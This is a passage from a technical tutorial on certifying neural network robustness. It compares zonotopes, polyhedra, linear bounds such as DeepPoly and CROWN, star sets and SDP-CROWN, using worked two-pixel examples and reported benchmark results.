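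The loss of precision depends on which generators are reduced. Reducing the segment's only generator, (0.3, −0.3), produces (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3), which gives the box again and loses property A. Reducing generators that are short or nearly parallel to an axis loses less. A generator that DeepZ has just added affects a single neuron, so it is already parallel to an axis and enclosing it in a box loses nothing. After the next weight matrix it usually affects many neurons, and enclosing it then discards the relations between them.

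### Equalities, binary coefficients and products

Three extensions change what the coefficients may do. Constrained zonotopes require them to satisfy linear equalities. With this addition they can represent every bounded polyhedron, including sets without symmetry. For example, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) is the set of points

(0.3 + 0.3 ε1, 0.3 + 0.3 ε2), where ε1 + ε2 + ε3 = −1.

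The third coefficient does not affect the point's coordinates directly, but requiring it to lie between −1 and 1 keeps their sum at or below 0.6. Constrained zonotopes still represent the output of affine layers exactly, and the intersection of two constrained zonotopes is another one. They can also enclose the graph of an unstable ReLU in a triangle with half the area of DeepZ's parallelogram. However, the simple formula for ranges no longer applies, so the certifier has to solve a linear program for each bound.

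Hybrid zonotopes also have binary coefficients, which must equal −1 or 1. Each choice of the binary coefficients selects one constrained zonotope, so the whole set is a union and can be bent or disconnected. The chain of (h2, h3) values from (0, 0.6) to (0, 0) to (0.6, 0) needs one binary coefficient β:

(0.3 + 0.3 ε1, 0.3 + 0.3 ε2), where ε1 ≤ β and ε2 ≤ −β.

If β = 1, the second condition forces ε2 to −1, so h3 is zero and h2 is free. If β = −1, h2 is zero and h3 is free. Extra coefficients turn the inequalities into equalities, as in the triangle. Hybrid zonotopes can thus represent the output of a ReLU layer exactly, but k binary coefficients allow up to 2^k combinations, which correspond to the case distinctions in complete verification.

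Polynomial zonotopes allow products and powers of coefficients. For example, the points (α, α²) with α between −1 and 1 form part of a parabola, which needs two generators but only one coefficient. The usual definition also includes ordinary generators with independent coefficients, which can represent approximation errors.

Multiplying two polynomial zonotopes gives another polynomial zonotope, which is useful when a network's weights are themselves uncertain. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) verify networks built as analog circuits, where small manufacturing differences change the weights. They model each weight as a polynomial in two properties of the transistors, plus an error term. The same coefficients appear in every layer, so the verifier tracks how one manufacturing difference affects all weights together. For a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, the set computation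 took 3.37 seconds per input, compared with 84,409 seconds for 1,000 circuit simulations. The guarantees became weak for large variations. The network classified 93% of 100 test images correctly without variation, but verified accuracy was 81% when the main parameters could vary by one standard deviation and 28% when they could vary by three.

Allowing products of coefficients does not let a zonotope exactly represent the bend that ReLU creates. On the chain above, h2 times h3 is always zero. If both were polynomials in the coefficients, one of them would have to be zero everywhere, because the product of two nonzero polynomials is never the zero polynomial. Neither is zero everywhere on the chain, so no polynomial zonotope equals it.

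### Chebyshev polynomials for smooth networks

Polynomial zonotopes suit networks with smooth activation functions better. The certifier replaces each activation function with a polynomial on the neuron's input range, computes with the polynomial exactly and adds a bound on the approximation error as a new generator. Most tools use a Taylor polynomial, which matches the function closely near the centre of the range. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses a Chebyshev polynomial instead, which fits the function across the whole range.

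The difference between Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials matters when the range is wide. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is smooth on the real line, but in the complex plane its denominator is zero at ±πi, so its Taylor series around 0 converges only within a distance of π. Sigmoid values stay between 0 and 1, yet on the range [−4, 4] the Taylor polynomial of degree 10 is off by up to 3.46, and higher degrees increase the error. The Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree is off by at most 0.00044. Xie and Alanwar prove that Chebyshev polynomials can reach any required accuracy on any such range if the degree is high enough.

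Chebyshev polynomials bring a much smaller gain in whole networks. One test used classifiers with two inputs and six hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons to find the points where the label stays the same when each input varies by up to 0.18. With polynomials of degree 4, the Taylor version left 58.0% of the input plane uncertified and the Chebyshev version 52.0%. The gaps were first measured at ten to twenty percentage points, but shrank to between five and seven after the Taylor version's error bounds were tightened. Each tanh layer added about 200 generators, and reducing them to 128 shrank the certified area by at most 1.3 percentage points. On ReLU layers, Chebyshev polynomials brought no gain and sometimes did slightly worse.

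Their test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is closer to the segment problem. All pixels become brighter or darker together by up to 0.30, and the contrast of the whole image changes by up to 30%. Two coefficients therefore describe every change to the 784 pixels. The classifier has six hidden tanh layers and a test accuracy of 97.1%. For 60 digits, Xie and Alanwar measured what fraction of these ranges each method could certify. The Chebyshev version certified a larger fraction than the Taylor version on every digit, by a factor of 1.12 on average. When only the contrast changed, the Chebyshev version certified the full range for 58 digits, the Taylor version for 52, and interval arithmetic for none.

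Xie and Alanwar write that interval arithmetic fails on all 60 digits at any positive fraction of the ranges. This can only refer to the fractions they tested, because interval arithmetic always certifies a correctly classified digit if the box is small enough. As a box shrinks to a single image, its interval bounds shrink to the network's actual output.

The comparison also combines both kinds of loss. The box around these images contains many others, some of which may have a different label. The reported results don't include ordinary zonotopes, although a zonotope with two generators describes the input set exactly if contrast changes before brightness and no pixel is clipped. So it remains unclear how much of the advantage over intervals comes from polynomials and how much from sharing two coefficients among all pixels.

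### What remains hard to check exactly

The relations that make zonotopes more precise also make exact computation harder. One example is minimising a weighted sum of neuron inputs and their ReLU outputs. Over a box, each neuron's contribution can be minimised separately by testing the two ends of its range and zero. Jordan and colleagues show that the same problem over a zonotope is equivalent to verifying a network with one hidden layer, which is NP-hard.

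They compromise by dividing the neurons into pairs. A two-dimensional zonotope with m generators has at most 2m corners, so each pair is quick to solve exactly, and the method loses only the relations between different pairs. In the two-pixel example, pairing h2 with h3 would give the exact maximum of y, 0.6.

Deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another is also hard. Let both have their centre at the origin, with generators g_j for the inner candidate and g'_k for the outer one. The first lies inside the second exactly when its support function is never larger, so that

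Σ_j |a·g_j| − Σ_k |a·g'_k| ≤ 0 for every direction a.

Since |v| = ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v), the left side is a ReLU network with one hidden layer and input a. The first zonotope is not contained in the second exactly when this network has a positive output for some a.

This containment problem was already known to be coNP-hard, which left open whether it becomes manageable in low dimensions. The simple method lists all corners of the inner zonotope and tests each with a linear program. With n generators in dimension d, there are on the order of n^(d−1) corners. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that certain logic problems need exponential time, the exponent in every algorithm's running time must grow in proportion to d.

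The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose vertices are divided into k groups has one vertex in each group such that all the chosen vertices are connected to each other. It builds a ReLU network with one input per group. The network's output has narrow peaks where an input equals a number that stands for a vertex in its group, and further peaks where the sum of two inputs stands for an edge. No two pairs of vertices have the same sum, so each of these sums identifies a single edge. The network reaches its highest possible output only if the required vertices exist. Removing the constants from the network then gives it the form needed for zonotopes.

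This hardness result matters when the outer set is a zonotope given by its generators, for instance when a user wants to know whether an earlier proof for one zonotope also covers another. A program can then use a faster test that is sound but incomplete. The result doesn't affect the last step of ordinary certification, where the acceptable set P consists of a few linear inequalities and a program can check each one directly with the support function.

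If the new input set is a segment, checking exactly whether a zonotope contains it is easy in any dimension. Zonotopes are convex, so a zonotope contains the segment if and only if it contains both endpoints, and Froese and colleagues' method needs only two linear programs.

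## Polyhedra and linear bounds

A polyhedron is the set of points x that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities. These can be written together as Ax ≤ b, where each row of the matrix A contains the coefficients of one inequality and the vector b contains the right-hand sides. A bounded polyhedron is called a convex polytope, and it can also be described as the smallest convex set that contains its vertices.

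The two-pixel segment has the vertices (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Its earlier description, 0.2 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.8 and x1 + x2 = 1, takes the form Ax ≤ b if we split the equation into x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1. Both descriptions are exact and work in any dimension. The segment between two MetaRoom images has two vertices with 5,376 values each. We can also describe it with 10,752 inequalities. Two give the range of one pixel that changes, and two more for each remaining pixel fix that pixel's value in terms of the first.

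Boxes and zonotopes are polyhedra, and so are the triangles and octahedra that zonotopes cannot represent. Polyhedra are still convex, so a single polyhedron cannot represent a bent chain of segments.

### Why general polyhedra grow

A bounded polyhedron can be described by its inequalities or by its vertices, and one list can be exponentially longer than the other. A box in n dimensions has 2n inequalities and 2^n vertices. The n-dimensional version of the octahedron, which contains all changes whose absolute values add up to at most a fixed amount, has 2n vertices and 2^n inequalities, one for each choice of signs.

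A certifier can't use the shorter description throughout, because the steps within a layer suit different ones. An affine layer is easy with vertices, since the certifier applies the layer to each vertex. To handle an unstable ReLU, the certifier cuts the polyhedron where the neuron's input is zero, sets that coordinate to zero on the negative side, and encloses both pieces in one new polyhedron. The cut is easy with inequalities, since it adds only one to the list, but the other two steps are easy with vertices.

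To set a coordinate to zero, the certifier has to remove a variable from the inequalities. It does this by combining every inequality that bounds the variable from below with every one that bounds it from above. With 100 of each, 200 inequalities become 10,000. Many of these are redundant, but finding them takes further computation, and removing another variable can multiply the number of inequalities again.

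In the two-pixel example none of this is a problem. The smallest polyhedron around the chain of (h2, h3) values is the triangle

h2 ≥ 0, h3 ≥ 0, h2 + h3 ≤ 0.6.

The third inequality already proves property B. However, in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) consider general polyhedra infeasible for networks with thousands of neurons because the number of inequalities grows exponentially.

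### One lower and one upper bound per neuron

Certifiers called polyhedral usually use a restricted form of polyhedra. DeepPoly, built by Singh and colleagues, stores one linear lower bound, one linear upper bound and a numerical range for each neuron. The linear bounds may refer only to earlier neurons. A network with n neurons therefore has 2n linear bounds, however deep it is. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which uses the same kind of bounds.

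For a weighted sum, both bounds are the sum itself. As with zonotopes, only an unstable ReLU needs an approximation. Let z be its input, with range [l, u], and let h be its output.

The upper bound is the straight line between the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

ReLU is convex, so its graph lies on or below this line over the range. Any line that is lower somewhere in the range passes below the graph at one of the two ends, so it is not an upper bound.

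The lower bound is h ≥ λz, where λ can be any number between 0 and 1. It holds when z is negative because h is 0 and λz is at most 0, and when z is positive because h equals z and λz is at most z.

The area between the two lines is u(u − l)/2 when λ = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 when λ = 1. DeepPoly and CROWN both use whichever λ gives the smaller area, so λ is 1 if u > −l and 0 if u < −l. When u = −l the areas are equal, and DeepPoly uses 0 while CROWN uses 1.

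DeepZ's parallelogram has area −ul, which is never smaller than the area of DeepPoly's region. For z in [−0.2, 0.6], DeepPoly's region has area 0.08 and DeepZ's has 0.12. But DeepPoly's region does not lie inside DeepZ's. At z = −0.2, DeepPoly's lower line is at −0.2 and DeepZ's is at −0.15. DeepZ can therefore sometimes prove a property that DeepPoly cannot.

The free choice of slope helps on average. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method whose lower and upper lines are parallel, as in DeepZ. They measured the largest noise radius each method could certify around 100 test images. On two large ReLU networks, CROWN's average radius was 19% to 26% larger, depending on the network and the distance measure. For per-pixel noise on CIFAR-10, the average radius was 0.00169 with CROWN and 0.00134 with Fast-Lin.

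CROWN also covers smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh. Where the curve bends in only one direction over a neuron's input interval, the line joining its endpoints bounds it on one side and a tangent bounds it on the other.

### Back-substitution

Back-substitution turns these bounds, which relate neurons to one another, into the numeric bounds required for a proof. It starts from the quantity in the property and replaces neurons by their bounds, layer by layer, until only input pixels remain. To find a lower bound, the certifier replaces each neuron with a positive coefficient by its lower bound and each neuron with a negative coefficient by its upper bound. For an upper bound, it does the reverse. After each replacement, it collects terms so that equal terms with opposite signs cancel.

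Take property B, with the box as input set, and let z = x1 − x2, which lies in [−0.6, 0.6].

1. The property concerns y = h2 + h3, and both coefficients are positive.
2. The upper bound for h2 is 0.5z + 0.3. The input of h3 is −z, which has the same range, so the upper bound for h3 is −0.5z + 0.3.
3. The sum is y ≤ 0.6.

The z terms cancel, so the upper bound is constant over the box and B holds. The lower bound is also exact. DeepPoly adds h2 ≥ 0 and h3 ≥ 0, CROWN adds h2 ≥ z and h3 ≥ −z, and both get y ≥ 0.

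The same cancellation helps with the earlier three-point classifier, 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). On [−a, a], back-substitution gives the exact minimum, 1 − a, so linear bounds certify all three points at every radius below 1. Interval bounds cannot do this for any ReLU network.

The ReLU in h1 is stable, so s = x1 + x2, and the certifier can check property A in one step by minimising this linear function over the input set. Over the box, the minimum is 0.4, with each pixel at its lower bound, so A fails. If the certifier keeps x1 + x2 = 1 as an input constraint, the minimum is 1 and A holds.

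DeepPoly can represent the constraint x1 + x2 = 1. Its bounds on x2 may refer to x1, so the lower and upper bounds can both be 1 − x1, and substituting them into x1 + x2 gives 1. Singh and colleagues nevertheless start their robustness proofs from a numerical lower and upper bound for each pixel. For a general polyhedron, the last step is a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. For a segment, comparing the function's values at the two endpoints is enough.

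The input set also matters before the last step. The certifier uses the range of each ReLU's input to choose the lines that bound that ReLU, and running a separate back-substitution for each neuron gives the tightest ranges. Suppose the network also contained ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.9). Its input ranges over [−0.5, 0.7] on the box, which makes the neuron unstable, but is always 0.1 on the segment, so the neuron needs no approximation there.

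A second hidden layer shows how the signs determine the choice of bounds. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, work through this network, with x1 in [−2, 2] and x2 in [−1, 3]:

- p1 = 2x1 + x2, p2 = −3x1 + 4x2
- q1 = 4 ReLU(p1) − 2 ReLU(p2), q2 = 2 ReLU(p1) + ReLU(p2)
- f = −2 ReLU(q1) + ReLU(q2)

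Intervals give p1 in [−5, 7], p2 in [−10, 18], q1 in [−36, 28] and q2 in [0, 32]. To bound f from below, the certifier starts at the output. ReLU(q1) has a negative coefficient, so its upper bound applies, which is 0.4375 q1 + 15.75. The neuron q2 is stable, so ReLU(q2) = q2. After inserting the definitions of q1 and q2, the certifier has

f ≥ −1.5 ReLU(p1) + 2.75 ReLU(p2) − 31.5.

Now ReLU(p1) has a negative coefficient and gets its upper bound, about 0.583 p1 + 2.917. ReLU(p2) has a positive coefficient and gets the lower bound 0. The result is

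f ≥ −1.75 x1 − 0.875 x2 − 35.875,

and the minimum over the input box is −42, at (2, 3).

| Method | Lower bound of f | Upper bound of f |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −56 | 32 |
| Back-substitution, lower slopes 0 | −42 | 24.3 |
| True range | −33 | 18.9 |

Marzari and colleagues set all lower slopes to 0 for simplicity. Under the area rule, the slope for p2 would have been 1, because 18 is larger than 10. The lower bound would then have been −10x1 + 10.125x2 − 35.875, with a minimum of −66, which is worse than the interval result. Linear bounds are therefore not always tighter than intervals, and it can help to compute both and keep the better one.

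Each substitution multiplies the coefficient matrix by the matrix of the preceding layer. A ReLU layer's matrix has the slopes on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A convolutional layer uses the same few weights at every image position, so its matrix can be stored compactly. But the slopes differ between neurons, so once the certifier multiplies the weights by them, each position needs its own coefficients. The number of earlier neurons in each bound also grows. In a small example in the 2026 paper by Singh and colleagues, an output depends on three neurons in the preceding layer and five input values. Their tool Scepter computes these patterns once for each network architecture, and it completed DeepPoly's analysis on a network with 13.6 million neurons.

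### The triangle relaxation and the single-neuron limit

DeepPoly and CROWN each keep one linear lower bound for an unstable ReLU, although h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z both hold. Keeping both lower bounds and the upper bound gives the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle relaxation, which Ehlers proposed in 2017, is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of ReLU on [l, u].

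On the shorter segment from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.2), z ranges from −0.2 to 0.6. DeepPoly uses h2 ≥ z and h3 ≥ 0, which give y ≥ −0.2, while DeepZ gave y ≥ −0.1. The triangles include both h2 ≥ 0 and h3 ≥ 0, so they give the exact bound y ≥ 0.

Back-substitution can't handle two lower bounds per neuron efficiently. If a sum contains p unstable neurons with positive coefficients, there are 2^p ways to choose a lower bound for each, and every choice gives a different lower bound for the sum. A linear program avoids enumerating these choices. It treats every neuron's value as a variable and includes all the triangle inequalities at once, as Roth (2021) explains in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*. But finding each neuron's range requires solving two linear programs, one for each end.

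Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, prove a limit on every method that replaces each ReLU separately by a convex region based only on the range of its input. These methods, which include DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN, cannot give a better bound than this linear program with the best ranges it can compute. Salman and colleagues also show that the same limit applies to certifiers that solve the dual problem, which searches directly for the best provable lower bound.

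They then measured how much the limit reduces precision, in experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time. For each network they bounded the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that have a counterexample nearby. The two networks below classify handwritten digits and have two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The bounds allow for noise of up to 0.1 per pixel.

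| Training method | Robust error from an exact solver | Upper bound from the linear program | Upper bound from a fast method |
|---|---|---|---|
| On images altered by an attack | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With certified bounds | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The exact solver had an hour per image and did not always finish, so the first row gives a range. Even at the upper end of that range, the best possible single-neuron relaxation overestimates the error by 27 percentage points, compared with less than 3 for the second network. So the limit matters much more for networks that were not trained to be easy to certify.

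The loss already appears with two neurons. Singh and colleagues use the sum

g = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1].

Both ReLU inputs range over [−2, 2]. The upper bounds are 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1 and 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1, and adding them gives g ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3. The triangle relaxation also gives 3, because at the input (1, 0) it allows both ReLUs to output 1.5. The true maximum is 2. Either ReLU can output 2 only when the other outputs 0, and inequalities that bound each neuron separately cannot express that.

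The "single-neuron" limit does not cover every method that relaxes each neuron separately. The triangle treats a ReLU as a function of one number, its input z, whereas *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) treats it as a function of all the values that make up z. Consider h = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), with both pixels between 0 and 1. Then z lies in [−1, 1], and the triangle's upper bound is h ≤ (x1 + x2)/2. But h ≤ x1 and h ≤ x2 also hold. At the input (1, 0), they give the exact value 0, whereas the triangle allows 0.5. According to the paper, a fast algorithm with such inequalities proved more than the strongest method within the limit, although it still relaxed each neuron separately.

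### Slopes, joint constraints and branching

Every lower slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so a certifier can choose slopes for the best final bound instead of the smallest area. In the network with two hidden layers, the bound on f is −42 when the slope for p2 is 0, −66 when it is 1, and −40.7 when it is about 0.08. On the shorter segment, the lower bounds h2 ≥ λ2 z and h3 ≥ −λ3 z add up to y ≥ (λ2 − λ3)z, so any two equal slopes give the exact bound y ≥ 0.

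The tool α-CROWN optimises the slopes in this way on large networks. Better slopes bring the result closer to the triangle limit but can't move it beyond that limit, because every choice of slopes still relaxes each neuron separately.

The k-ReLU method, which Roth describes, uses multi-neuron constraints. It takes groups of k neurons, bounds combinations of their inputs, such as sums and differences, and derives inequalities that link their outputs. In the example with g, the sum of the two ReLU inputs is 2x1 and the difference is 2x2, and both lie in [−2, 2]. The absolute values of the inputs therefore add up to at most 2. Since ReLU(z) is never larger than |z|, the outputs also add up to at most 2. This one inequality gives the exact maximum of g. But a layer with 1,000 unstable neurons has 499,500 pairs, so a certifier has to choose which groups are worth constraining.

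Larger groups alone do not make a certifier complete. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that multi-neuron relaxations remain incomplete however much computation they receive. The two-pixel network shows why, if we add a second hidden layer that computes

m = h2 − ReLU(h2 − h3).

The value m is the smaller of h2 and h3, so it is zero for every input. The pair (h2, h3) takes the values (0, 0.6) and (0.6, 0), and any convex set that contains both also contains their midpoint, (0.3, 0.3), where m is 0.3. A certifier that passes one convex set from the first hidden layer to the second therefore cannot prove m ≤ 0.2, even if it considers all neurons of a layer together.

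The same paper gives two ways to restore completeness. One rewrites the original as an equivalent network that is easier to analyse, and the other divides the set into convex pieces. In the example, cutting the chain at (0, 0) gives two straight segments, and m is zero on each.

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) gives a more favourable result for functions of one input. For every such function that is continuous and piecewise linear, there is a network with a single hidden layer for which multi-neuron relaxations give exact bounds. With intervals, no such network exists even for some convex functions. The result is relevant to segments because a network restricted to a segment is a function of one number. But it only guarantees that a suitable network exists, and a certifier has to work with the network it is given.

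Branching, which makes a certifier complete by splitting the problem into cases, also goes past the triangle limit, because a split neuron is linear in each case. In the example with g, splitting only on the sign of x1 + x2 gives an upper bound of 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 in the positive case, which still reaches 3. Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 as well gives four cases, with g equal to 2x1, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 or 0, and none exceeds 2.

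Marzari and colleagues describe a procedure that ends when the certifier has proved every case or found a counterexample. Splitting on a neuron adds an inequality such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0 to the case. Later bounds are tighter if they account for this inequality, just as they are if they account for a constraint on the input.

Marzari and colleagues tighten the bounds by estimating each neuron's range from random inputs. A sampled range is never too wide, but it can miss extreme values. Their guarantees therefore hold only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%, and the method is not sound, which would require a proof for every input.

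### Star sets

Star sets combine the generators of a zonotope with the inequalities of a polyhedron. A star set has a centre c, basis vectors v1, …, vp and a list of linear inequalities on the coefficients. It contains all points

c + α1 v1 + … + αp vp, where the coefficients satisfy Cα ≤ d.

If the inequalities only require each coefficient to lie between −1 and 1, the star set is a zonotope. If the centre is zero and there is one basis vector per pixel, with 1 for that pixel and 0 elsewhere, the coefficients are the pixel values and the star set is an ordinary polyhedron. Bounded star sets can represent the same sets as the constrained zonotopes of the previous section, which use equations where star sets use inequalities.

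This form makes affine maps and cuts, the two basic operations on polyhedra, easy to compute. An affine layer changes only the centre and the basis vectors, to Wc + b and Wv1, …, Wvp. The inequalities constrain only the coefficients, so they stay the same and there are no variables to eliminate. A cut adds one inequality on the coefficients. Finding a neuron's range requires solving linear programs, as with constrained zonotopes.

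A certifier can treat an unstable ReLU exactly by splitting the star set in two where the neuron's input is zero. In the part where the input is negative, it sets the neuron's entry to zero in the centre and in every basis vector. Each split can double the number of star sets.

The two-pixel segment has centre (0.5, 0.5), basis vector (0.3, −0.3) and one coefficient α between −1 and 1. After the first affine layer, the inputs of the three ReLUs are 1, 0.6α and −0.6α. One cut at α = 0 is enough for both unstable neurons, and the hidden values are

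- (1, 0.6α, 0) for α between 0 and 1
- (1, 0, −0.6α) for α between −1 and 0.

These two star sets are exactly the chain of segments. In each, s is 1 and y is at most 0.6, so both properties hold.

To avoid the growing number of sets, the certifier can use the triangle relaxation instead. It then introduces a new coefficient for the output of each unstable neuron. For h2 this is α2, with the inequalities

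α2 ≥ 0, α2 ≥ 0.6α, α2 ≤ 0.3α + 0.3.

For h3 it adds α3 with the same inequalities, except that α has the opposite sign. The two upper bounds again sum to 0.6, so a single star set is also enough to prove both properties. The star set is larger than the chain because it contains h2 = h3 = 0.3 at α = 0.

If the certifier starts from the box, the star set has two coefficients, α1 for the left pixel and α2 for the right, and property A fails as before. The constraint x1 + x2 = 1 becomes α1 + α2 = 0. Adding it to the inequalities restricts the box to the segment.

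## Precision and cost side by side

The support function, which gives neuron ranges on zonotopes, can also be used to compare sets stored in different ways. For a coefficient vector a, it is the largest value of a·x on the set. An enclosure's maximum minus the true set's maximum is the precision lost for that linear function.

### One maximum for each form

With m for the centre of a set, the maxima are:

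- box with radii r_i: a·m + Σ_i |a_i| r_i
- zonotope with generators g_j: a·m + Σ_j |a·g_j|
- segment from p to q: the larger of a·p and a·q
- Euclidean ball with radius ρ: a·m + ρ‖a‖₂
- polyhedron Ax ≤ b: the solution of a linear program, which maximises a·x subject to these inequalities

Here ‖a‖₂ is the 2-norm of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The formula for the ball holds because the ball's farthest point in direction a is m + ρa/‖a‖₂.

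Boxes with equal radii and Euclidean balls are both sets of all points x within distance ρ of a center m, measured in a p-norm. The maximum of a·x over such a set is a·m + ρ‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and the q-norm is called the dual norm. A box has p = ∞ and q = 1, and a Euclidean ball has p = q = 2. For p = 1 the set is an octahedron and the dual norm of a is its largest |a_i|, so the maximum is easy to compute even though the octahedron has 2^n inequalities in n dimensions and no zonotope represents it exactly.

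The next table assumes n pixels, p generators or basis vectors, and k inequalities.

| Form | Numbers stored | Work for one maximum | Affine layer | Unstable ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 2n | about 2n multiplications | encloses the result in a new box | exact for the box |
| Segment | 2n | 2n multiplications | exact | exact, but the segment may bend |
| Zonotope | n(p + 1) | about n(p + 1) multiplications | exact | adds a generator |
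| Euclidean ball | n + 1 | about 2n multiplications | gives an ellipsoid, usually tilted | result is generally not an ellipsoid |
| Polyhedron | k(n + 1) | linear program with n variables | exact, but may require removing variables | encloses both cases in a new polyhedron |
| Star set | (n + k)(p + 1) | linear program with p variables | exact | exact with splitting |

The table omits linear bounds because they don't change the input set. The last step of back-substitution can use any input set over which a linear function is easy to maximize.

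On the two-pixel segment, the maximum of x1 + x2 is 1. The enclosing box gives 1.6, and so does the smallest enclosing ball, which has radius 0.424. For x1 alone, the box gives the correct maximum, 0.8, but the ball gives 0.924. In any dimension, the smallest ball around a segment is never a tighter enclosure than the segment's box. The box's corners are the same distance from the centre as the segment's ends, so the ball contains the whole box.

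The support function cannot distinguish a set from its convex hull. Every linear function has the same maximum over the bent chain of (h2, h3) values as over the triangle around it, although only the triangle contains points where h2 and h3 are both positive. Those points can still make the analysis lose precision at the next ReLU.

### Putting a Euclidean ball in a box

Suppose the input set consists of all images within Euclidean distance ρ of one image. The smallest box around it allows each pixel to change by up to ρ. Using the box replaces ρ‖a‖₂ in the formula for the maximum of a·x with ρ‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a's entries. For a = (3, 4), the term rises from 5ρ to 7ρ.

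The ratio of the two norms depends on how evenly the weights are spread. It is 1 if only one weight is nonzero and reaches its maximum, √n, if all weights have the same size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the maximum is about 55. Weights drawn from a normal distribution give a ratio of about 44, or 80% of the maximum.

There is no such limit for a segment. The sum x1 + x2 is constant on the two-pixel segment, but it varies by 0.6 in each direction on the box.

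Certifiers based on linear bounds can avoid losing precision at the last step of back-substitution by using the formula for the ball, but they still lose precision at the ReLUs. They choose the lines around each ReLU from that neuron's range alone, so their combined bound has to hold for every combination of values in those ranges, and these combinations again form a box.

An example from Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, shows the effect with two neurons. Let (x1, x2) lie in the ball of radius 1 around (0, 0), and consider the sum ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2). Since ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, the sum equals

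(x1 + x2)/2 + (|x1| + |x2|)/2.

On the box, |x1| + |x2| can reach 2, so the smallest constant that bounds the second term is 1. On the ball, the sum can only reach √2, so 0.707 is enough. Over the ball, the resulting bound has a maximum of 1.707 with the box's constant and 1.414 with the ball's constant, and the true maximum is 1.414. With n neurons, the constants are n/2 for the box and √n/2 for the ball.

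### How SDP-CROWN uses the ball at the ReLUs

SDP-CROWN computes this smaller constant for any centre and any coefficients. It starts from a lower bound of the form

c·ReLU(x) ≥ g·x + h,

keeps the slopes g that the certifier α-CROWN has chosen for the box, and improves the offset h.

The derivation in the paper goes through semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that can include products of neuron values. A full semidefinite relaxation needs about n² variables for a layer of n neurons and takes roughly cubic time. The formula that comes out is simple enough to derive directly. Every x in the ball satisfies ‖x − m‖₂² − ρ² ≤ 0. Multiplying this quantity by λ/2, for some positive λ, and adding it to c·ReLU(x) − g·x can therefore only lower the value. The new expression is a sum with one term per neuron, so each term can be minimised separately, once for positive and once for negative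 x_i. Adding up the minima gives

h = −½ (λ(ρ² − ‖m‖₂²) + ‖φ‖₂²/λ), with φ_i = min(c_i − g_i − λm_i, g_i + λm_i, 0).

The bound is sound for every positive λ, so a certifier can optimize λ together with the slopes, which adds one parameter per layer. In the example, c = (−1, −1) and g = (−0.5, −0.5), so both entries of φ are −0.5. The best λ is 0.707, which gives h = −0.707 as before.

For a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero, Chiu and colleagues prove that this offset is the best possible for the given slopes, and that it improves on the box by at most a factor of √n. A later passage of the paper has "at least", which can't be right because there is no improvement when only one entry of φ is nonzero. For deeper networks and other centres, they rely on experiments.

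The evaluation used 200 images per network. All the networks were trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change with the input. The percentages below are verified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the tool proves robust. The times are averages per image.

| Network and radius | α-CROWN | Linear program | SDP-CROWN | Limit from attacks |
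|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 9% (75 s) | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 54% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall, 0.3 | 0% (17 s) | 10% (0.6 h) | 81.5% (12 s) | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C, 24/255 | 24.5% (5.8 s) | 24.5% (0.3 h) | 42.5% (10 s) | 47% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge, 8/255 | 2.5% (47 s) | too slow | 63.5% (73 s) | 72.5% |

The linear program is the triangle relaxation with the tightest neuron ranges it can compute. Salman and colleagues had shown that no single-neuron method can be tighter than this. Its input set was the exact ball, so its poor results don't come from approximating the input. SDP-CROWN can be tighter because it bounds all the neurons in a layer together.

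On the fully connected network, a full semidefinite relaxation was more precise than SDP-CROWN. It reached 53%, nearly the limit, but took 0.3 hours per image. A method with branching and extra constraints reached 41% on the same network.

Linear bounds do worst in comparison with LipNaive, which just multiplies one norm per layer to bound how much the output can change. On ConvLarge, LipNaive certified 47.5% of the images, while the strongest tools with branching certified 6%. The training favours LipNaive because it keeps that product small.

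### Loss from the set and loss from the lines

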